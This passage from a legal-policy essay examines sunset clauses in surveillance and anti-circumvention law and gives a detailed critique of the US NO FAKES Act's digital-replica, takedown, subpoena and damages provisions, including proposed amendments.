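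Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, which supports the objection that renewal is automatic. None of the renewals included a general requirement to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. A House amendment to add one failed on a 212–212 tie in 2024. However, that year's renewal wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law and cut the term to two years.

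The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Part of the fall came before the 2024 law, after the FBI tightened its own rules. Section 702's approaching expiry date may have encouraged the FBI to do this. If so, the sunset clause had a benefit that doesn't appear in voting records.

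In April 2026 the House refused both an 18-month and a five-year extension. Congress instead moved the deadline by ten days and then, on April 30, to June 12, which is the latest renewal. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the House had also passed a three-year version, but the Senate declined to take it up.

In early June, a three-year renewal of Section 702 with moderate reforms still looked possible. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the power while Pulte was the pick. Section 702 then lapsed for the first time.

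So renewal was not automatic, but the outcome depended on an appointment rather than on the evidence about warrants. That is not necessarily a fault, since concern about who will control a surveillance power is a good reason to hesitate over it. Without the deadline, Congress could not have acted on that concern so quickly.

The lapse changed little in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders issued before the repeal stay in force until they expire. The court had approved another year of surveillance in March, so collection can continue until March 17, 2027, and a company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of $250,000 a day. After that date, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

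The Brennan Center (2026), which campaigns for a warrant rule, accused the section's supporters of trying to get a renewal without reforms by claiming that surveillance would "go dark" in June. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, agreed that the lapse was not a catastrophe. But he thought companies might challenge their orders in court, and that it was irresponsible to accept a risk Congress could have eliminated.

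In November the administration asked Congress to restore the power. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to restore it before the newly elected members arrive in January. One plan is to add it to the annual defence bill, but as of November 18 negotiators had not decided whether to do so. More than 25 civil society groups object that this would avoid a proper debate. Their objection is reasonable, because hardly any member will vote down the whole defence budget over one surveillance clause.

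### Exemptions under section 1201

The US anti-circumvention law permanently bans breaking digital locks, but the exemptions officials grant under it expire. Every three years, people who want to break a lock for a lawful purpose can petition the U.S. Copyright Office. To get a new exemption, they must show that the ban is hindering lawful uses of some class of works, or probably will within three years. Copyright owners can oppose the petitions. The head of the Office then recommends a decision to the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final one.

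The round that ended in October 2024 renewed exemptions for security research, repairs to cars and tractors, and the use of film clips in criticism and teaching, among others. It added one for repairing commercial kitchen equipment such as soft-serve ice cream machines. The Librarian refused one for researchers who bypass the safeguards on AI systems to test them for bias and other faults. The Office thought the research valuable, but found too little evidence that section 1201 was the obstacle rather than the companies' terms and account bans.

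The exemptions last three years because locks and markets change, and someone who has to break a lock today may be able to buy a licensed copy later. That is reasonable, but users bear the burden of each deadline. In 2012 the Librarian declined to renew the permission to unlock newly bought phones for use on another network, because buyers could already get unlocked ones. The permission ended in January 2013, and Congress restored it in August 2014 after more than 100,000 people petitioned the White House, but few groups of users are big enough to get a law passed.

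Since the 2018 round, a user who wants a renewal has only had to submit a short declaration that the need continues, and an opponent has had to bring new evidence. This has made renewals much easier, but they are still temporary.

Congress did not let the Librarian make exceptions to the separate ban on supplying tools, because a tool sold to a mechanic works just as well for a pirate. A café owner may therefore bypass the lock on her ice cream machine, but no firm may legally sell her a device for doing so. The permission is most useful to people who can write their own software. A bill could let suppliers sell to exempt users after checking who the buyers are, though some tools would reach the wrong people.

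### Writing the clause

End dates matter most for the parts of an AI harm bill that are easiest to repurpose, usually scanning duties, databases and powers to demand data. A ban on publishing fake sexual images and the victim's right to sue can be permanent, so that victims don't lose these protections if a renewal vote fails. Exemptions for researchers, patients and satirists should last as long as the ban they apply to.

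A term of three to five years gives officials time to collect evidence and companies time to recover their compliance costs. Extending section 702 for ten days or six weeks produced no new evidence about it. Drafters should set the expiry date well away from elections and long recesses. They can also include a requirement for a separate vote on renewal. A later legislature could ignore that requirement, but only openly.

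Whoever wants a power renewed should have to show what it achieved, how often people used it for something else, and why a narrower version would not be enough. The EU's second reading put the burden on opponents instead, letting the law return unless they could gather an absolute majority.

A bill should require data on how the law is working a full year before its end date, and allow only one short extension if the data are late. The European Commission must report on the July law 18 months after it took effect, in early 2028, only about two months before the law ends. In 2025 the Commission proposed the extension more than three months before the deadline. If it keeps to that timetable, it will propose the next one before it has published the evidence. The data should include error rates, leads that helped a victim, and every request to use the system for another purpose. Small services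 will need a simple form, and police will need to withhold details of open cases.

An independent evaluator should see the underlying records as well as the published totals, because the Commission will be judging a law that it proposed. The EU's data protection supervisor is independent, but he gave his opinion on February 16, less than seven weeks before the April deadline. An evaluator who starts a year earlier costs money and may disagree with victims' groups about what counts as success, so those groups should have a say in how it is measured.

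The EU's exemption ended in a day, while surveillance under section 702 can continue for nine months after the section is repealed. An abrupt end cuts off investigations, and a long wind-down removes most of the pressure the deadline was meant to create. A fixed period of about 90 days would let police finish urgent cases while companies stopped collecting anything new. The July law limits storage of suspected material to 12 months but doesn't cover what happens to the scanning systems after 2028. A bill should require operators to switch such systems off when the law ends, delete their data except for evidence in open cases, and not use them for any other purpose. A child-protection body could keep the list of known images so that a later legislature could resume matching without rebuilding it.

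## A full check of one bill: the NO FAKES Act of 2026

The NO FAKES Act is a US bill that would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and face. Its drafters had to make nearly every decision that can come up in an AI harm bill, from defining the offence to choosing an end date.

The bill addresses a real harm. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, gives two examples. "Heart on My Sleeve", a song made with AI copies of Drake's and The Weeknd's voices, drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming services removed it. In Maryland, police charged a high school athletic director with using AI to fake a recording of his principal making racist remarks. A school principal usually has nobody to defend him the way record companies defend pop stars.

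S. 4591 is the fourth version of the NO FAKES Act, after a draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). It was introduced on May 20, 2026, with a companion bill in the House. Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Marsha Blackburn lead the Senate sponsors. Supporters include record companies, film studios, SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, YouTube and RAINN, a charity for victims of sexual violence.

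The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18. *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the vote was unanimous. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that four senators from both parties raised concerns, mostly about free speech, but let the bill through.

On September 30 Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Ted Cruz blocked it. He asked whether the AI images that President Trump shares, or satire from *The Onion*, might break the law, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early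 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Blackburn has also tried to put the bill into a larger package with child safety rules, age verification and limits on state AI laws. The bill would then get no separate vote. Critics object to putting section 702 in the defence bill for the same reason.

### The definition of a replica

The committee rewrote several clauses, so this check uses the version it reported on June 24 (U.S. Senate, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026). That version defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or likeness. It covers only performances the person did not actually give, or real ones whose character someone materially altered. This definition is harder to repurpose than that of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which might cover a human impressionist.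 It also excludes cartoons and crude composites.

The offence is making a replica available to the public without authorisation. It does not require deception, commercial use or harm, and labelling the clip as AI-made is no defence. A fan who posts a clearly labelled AI duet for free is therefore liable unless an exemption applies. Supporters reasonably argue that a labelled clone can still replace a paid singer, but the offence is not limited to the scams and impersonations that the bill's sponsors emphasise.

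The offence may also miss one of those harms, scam calls. Blackburn defended the bill as a tool against scammers, but a criminal who phones one grandmother in her grandson's cloned voice has probably not made anything available to the public.

People who post replicas are liable only if they actually know that the replica is unauthorised, or deliberately avoid finding out. Someone who innocently shares a clip is protected if they remove it once they learn it is unauthorised. This standard is harder on victims than the "reasonably should have known" standard that the court upheld in *State v. Casillas*. The committee also protected people who create a replica that resembles a stranger by coincidence, if the stranger is not publicly known or the likeness has no commercial value.

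### Liability for tools

Like section 1201 of the DMCA, the bill bans a tool if it is primarily designed for a prohibited use, has limited commercial use apart from that, or is marketed for it. The bill's tests apply only to making replicas of a "specifically identified individual". Someone who sells a program advertised as a Drake voice generator would be liable. The maker of a service that clones any voice from a short recording probably would not be, and the bill expressly shields such products from liability for what users publish.

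This nexus gives strong protection against the kind of suit that Chamberlain brought over garage door openers. It also explains why a general AI developer can easily support the bill, as OpenAI does, saying it is "all in". The drawback is that a person who cannot find whoever cloned her voice will usually have no claim against the service that did the cloning.

### Notice, removal and keeping copies down

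A complainant sends the platform an electronically signed notice that identifies the person and the material. The notice must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exemption applies. The platform must remove the material as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible" and tell both parties. The bill sets no fixed number of hours for removal.

The sponsors added a counter-notice in 2026 to protect free speech. The poster must sign it on paper in front of a notary, give her address, telephone number and email, explain why the removal was a mistake, and accept that the complainant can sue her in federal court. The complainant needs none of this formality. Even then, the platform restores the material only if it "opts" to, and it must wait at least 14 days. The DMCA's procedure kept McCain's campaign videos offline in 2008, but it at least gives services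 a legal reason to restore material on a timetable.

The trade group NetChoice, which represents large internet companies, called the counter-notice system "unworkable" and said the bill would push platforms to remove too much. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), written for EFF, describes the bill as another layer of internet censorship that fails to target the real privacy harms. NetChoice's members would pay for compliance, but readers can check the 14-day wait and the notary provision in the bill's text.

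After a valid notice, sites that mainly host users' uploads must also use digital fingerprints to remove later copies. The bill's definition of a fingerprint requires that a false match be practically impossible, which excludes classifiers. The bill also disclaims any other duty to monitor. Victims still have to report copies that were already online, because the removal duty covers only later uploads.

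Matching also catches news reports that show the same clip, as with the terrorist-content database. The bill does not require matching to stop after a successful counter-notice, or forbid anyone to use the fingerprint system for another purpose. BT's experience with Cleanfeed is a reason to add a ban on such reuse before the systems exist.

The matching duty has no size threshold, so a small video site would need the same capability as YouTube, which already runs a matching system. Hive, which sells software for detecting AI content, endorsed the bill. The endorsement shows a commercial interest but doesn't show that Hive influenced the wording.

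### Finding out who posted it

The subpoena clause is the part of the bill most open to use for surveillance, but it has attracted less attention than the removal rules. Anyone entitled to send a notice can ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena that orders a platform to identify the poster. The applicant files the notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn statement that the information will be used only to protect rights under the law. If the papers are in order, the clerk must sign. No judge considers whether the video is satire, and the bill does not require anyone to warn the poster.

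Victims need some way to identify anonymous abusers, and the DMCA has a similar subpoena. But the bill's limit on use depends on the applicant's own declaration, much as Poole council decided for itself whether its surveillance was proper. An employer or a politician could learn a critic's name by sending a formally correct notice, and would not have to sue afterwards.

### Selling, licensing and inheriting the right

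In a statement published by Representative Maria Salazar's office, Coons speaks of everyone's right to "own and protect" their voice. The bill calls this right property, but nobody can sell theirs during their lifetime. The committee extended this ban to transfers through bankruptcy, debt collection and court orders. This extension is one of the bill's best safeguards and would defeat a claim like Fred Goldman's for O.J. Simpson's right of publicity.

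A living person can still grant an exclusive licence for up to ten years. She must sign a written agreement with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. As introduced, the bill would have let her representative sign instead, as managers often do, but the committee removed that option for living adults. These rules answer much of Rothman's criticism of the 2024 bills, although three gaps remain:

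- The bill does not stop a company from pressing her to renew every ten years, or from requiring an option to renew in the first contract.
- Recordings made under a licence can stay in use after it ends, on the licence's terms. This protects finished films, but a label could also make hundreds of cloned songs in the last year and release them later.
- Liability does not reach conduct covered by a contract signed before the law passes, so the *America's Got Talent* contestants who gave up their rights permanently would gain nothing against the producers.

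For children, a licence lasts at most five years, ends at 18 and needs a court's approval. Those limits would have helped Brooke Shields. However, none of the licence rules apply if a union contract that addresses digital replicas governs the deal. Unions may protect adult performers better than Congress does, but the exception also means that a child actor's licence on a union production doesn't need a court's approval or automatically end at 18.

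After death the right passes to heirs, who can sell it. It lasts ten years, and the holder can then renew it for five years at a time, up to a limit of 70 years, by showing recent authorised public use. The committee made renewal much easier by counting the commercial availability of an old recording or film as use, so one album on a streaming service could be enough to renew the right.

The bill would also revive rights in people who died long ago. If someone died at least ten years before the law passes, the rights holder can register within 90 days of the law taking effect and must show use in the previous two years. Marilyn Monroe's films are still on sale, so whoever holds her rights could probably control AI replicas of her until August 2032, although the Ninth Circuit ruled against her estate in 2012. This clause invites rent-seeking. The best arguments for it are that it covers only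 digital replicas, so photographers' families could still sell their pictures, and that renewals appear in a public register.

### Who may sue, and for how much

The person depicted can sue, as can a child's parent or anyone who holds the right under a licence. A company with an exclusive recording contract can sue over a replica of its artist without asking her or sharing the award, as it can under Tennessee law. The RIAA, the record companies' trade group, says the bill would reduce costly litigation. Using one federal law would be cheaper for labels than using many state ones.

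| Defendant | Fixed damages for each work |
|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 |
| Platform making a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 |
| Platform not making such an effort | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 |
| Other company | $25,000 |

A plaintiff can instead claim actual damages and the defendant's profits if these come to more, and can also claim punitive damages for wilful conduct. Counting damages per work avoids most of the problem that White Castle faced, because an individual owes $5,000 for a work whether ten people or a million watch it. A platform that makes no effort to comply reaches the cap for a work after 150 displays. The bill sets no limit on the total across works, but a platform can avoid liability for its users' posts by acting on notices.

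Winning plaintiffs always recover reasonable legal fees, while winning defendants recover theirs only if the suit was not brought in good faith. A firm could collect exclusive licences from many people and send settlement demands to fans, much as film companies send them to downloaders. The knowledge requirement and the ten-year limit make this less attractive than copyright trolling, but they do not rule it out.

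Under the bill, a platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a clip is not a digital replica owes only actual damages. The bill does not extend this limit to a platform that accepts the clip is a replica but reasonably believes it is satire.

The bill improves on the DMCA's treatment of false notices. A sender who knowingly misrepresents the facts, or fails to consider in good faith whether an exemption applies, owes $25,000, or the victim's losses plus legal fees if those are higher. The DMCA offered Stephanie Lenz no fixed sum. But an honest belief, even a careless one, would probably still be enough to avoid the penalty, as it was in her case. The same penalty applies to false counter-notices, and it will frighten a student with a video channel more than a campaign or a record label.

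### Exemptions, state law and review

The bill exempts replicas used in:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage, if the replica is relevant to the subject
- documentary, historical or biographical works, even partly fictionalised ones, unless they give the false impression of an authentic recording
- commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- fleeting or negligible appearances, and advertisements for exempt works

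None of these exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas. They mostly apply independently of the First Amendment, whereas Tennessee's apply only as far as it does. Under the bill, the makers of *Feud* would have had a good defence against Olivia de Havilland. The satire exemption is less certain because the satire must be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest". Senators Cruz and Mike Lee have reason to worry about how a moderator would apply those words.

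Libraries, archives and nonprofit universities have their own exemption, which the sponsors say will protect the study of replicas. It does not cover independent researchers or commercial archives, which would have to rely on the scholarship exemption. Senator Alex Padilla thought the bill was much improved but still wanted its duties better tailored to streaming services, video games and platforms of different sizes. The reported text partly addresses his concern about games by excluding what players create in them from the definition of user uploads.

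Sponsors say the bill would override future state laws on digital replicas. NetChoice is right that it would not set a uniform standard, because it preserves claims under state law that existed on January 2, 2025, and state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. Victims would keep stronger state remedies, but someone who posts one song could face both a federal and a Tennessee claim. Elvis Presley's heirs could also keep enforcing Tennessee's right, which could last indefinitely, after the federal one expires.

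The bill has no end date and requires no review. It also doesn't require anyone to publish how many notices, counter-notices or subpoenas it leads to, although a passage that RIAA quotes in support of the bill urges Congress to prevent people from abusing such a law to silence speech.

### The results

| Clause | Effect on repurposing | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a replica | Mostly resists, but has no link to deception | ELVIS Act and impressionists |
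| Tools | Resists, and misses general cloning services | *Chamberlain* |
| Notice and removal | Invites | DMCA notices |
| Counter-notice | Too weak to deter misuse | McCain's videos |
| Digital fingerprints | Mixed: accurate, but open to new uses | Cleanfeed |
| Subpoena | Invites | Poole council |
| No sale during life | Resists | Goldman's claim on Simpson |
| Licence limits | Mostly resists | *America's Got Talent* contracts |
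| Minors | Resists, except under union contracts | Brooke Shields |
| Up to 70 years after death | Invites | Monroe's estate |
| Record companies' suits | Invites | ELVIS Act |
| Damages | Resists runaway totals, but pushes platforms to remove | White Castle |
| False notices | Resists better than the DMCA | *Lenz* |
| Exemptions | Mostly resist, with vague wording on satire | *de Havilland* |
| State law | Leaves old claims available | Presley's heirs |
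| End date and review | None | EU scanning law |

### A satirist's video

Suppose a woman who posts under a pseudonym makes a realistic AI video of a senator singing a thank-you song to his donors. She labels it satire. Fifteen days before the election, his campaign reports it.

1. *Day 0.* A campaign worker fills in the platform's form, which takes a few minutes. She states that she believes no exemption applies, and swears only that she has authority to act for the senator.

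2. *Day 1.* The platform removes the video and tells both sides. If it had kept the video and been wrong, it would have owed $25,000. Suppose again that a post is worth $1 to the platform and that a wrongly kept one has a 1% chance of costing the full sum. Removal is then cheaper whenever the chance that the notice is valid exceeds about 0.4%. When a local news site uploads the same file to report on the dispute, fingerprint matching removes that too.

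3. *Day 3.* The satirist visits a notary and sends a counter-notice. The fee is small, but the platform has to pass on a copy, with her real name and address, if it plans to restore the video. The campaign may already know who she is, since it could have asked a court clerk for a subpoena on Day 0.

4. *Day 17.* This is the earliest day on which the platform may put the video back, two days after the vote. It is free to do nothing. If the campaign has sued, the video must stay down, and the bill sets no date for its return.

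She would probably win on the satire exemption if a court heard the case, but she has little financial reason to sue. Assume each side spends $15,000 on legal costs. If she sues over a false notice, the likely award is $25,000 in total, because legal fees count only toward the alternative measure of damages and are not added to the $25,000. She therefore needs a 60% chance of winning to break even. To defend the notice, the campaign worker need only say that she watched the video and honestly thought it would mislead voters.

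If the campaign sues the satirist and she has a 20% chance of losing, defending the case costs her 0.2 × ($5,000 + $15,000) + $15,000 = $19,000 on average. Deleting the video costs her nothing. The campaign can therefore get the video taken down without a ruling on whether it was lawful.

The same steps work well for the principal in Maryland. He could have a fake recording removed for free, have later copies blocked and learn who posted it. Any change made to protect the satirist will slow at least one of these steps for the principal.

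### Changes to the weak clauses

*Restoration.* Platforms should have to restore material within 14 days of a counter-notice unless the complainant sues, and within two days if it depicts a candidate or official and carries a clear satire label. An electronic signature should be enough for a counter-notice, and the platform should withhold the poster's address until a court orders its release. Someone whose voice has been cloned would have to sue to keep a disputed clip down, which she may not be able to afford. Sexually explicit replicas should stay down throughout the dispute.

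*Honest mistakes about exemptions.* The protection for reasonable belief should cover a platform that reasonably believes material is satire, news or otherwise exempt, if it records its reasons. If the platform was wrong, the victim could then recover only her actual losses from it, which she can seldom prove. She could still get a court order for removal, and fixed damages from the poster.

A judge should approve each subpoena after the poster has had a chance to object anonymously, and the law should forbid any other use of the poster's name. The approval process could delay a victim by several weeks. An immediate order to preserve the platform's records would protect the evidence, but an abuser could keep posting during the delay.

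The penalty for false notices should cover recklessness and add legal fees to the $25,000. The fixed sum could be much lower for an individual's first mistaken notice, to avoid frightening people who report clones of their own voices in a panic. Some would still hesitate to report, and the clones of their voices would stay online longer.

Fingerprint matching should stop once a clip is lawfully restored, and the bill should bar any court or agency from ordering that the system be used for another purpose, regardless of other laws. News reports need a quick exemption, though victims would then have to complain separately about copies disguised as news.

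Record companies should need the artist's consent to sue and should share any award with her, although this would delay some suits. Licenses for children on union productions should need court approval and end when the child turns 18, as they do for other children. A child whose voice is cloned would lose no legal protection, but she may lose some long-term work.

*Rights after death.* A single 20-year term, with no revival of rights for people who died long ago, would remove most of the rent-seeking. Living victims would lose no protection, though their heirs would have less to sell.

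The bill should require cloning services to take reasonable precautions against copying people without consent, as the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes does. This would help victims but reduce privacy, because a service can recognise and refuse a victim's voice only if it holds a sample. The law would therefore have to forbid any other use of that sample.

Finally, the fingerprint and subpoena clauses should expire after five years unless Congress renews them, and platforms should publish yearly counts of notices, refusals, restorations and subpoenas. If the clauses lapsed, a victim could still sue, but she would have to report every new copy herself and ask a judge for the poster's name.
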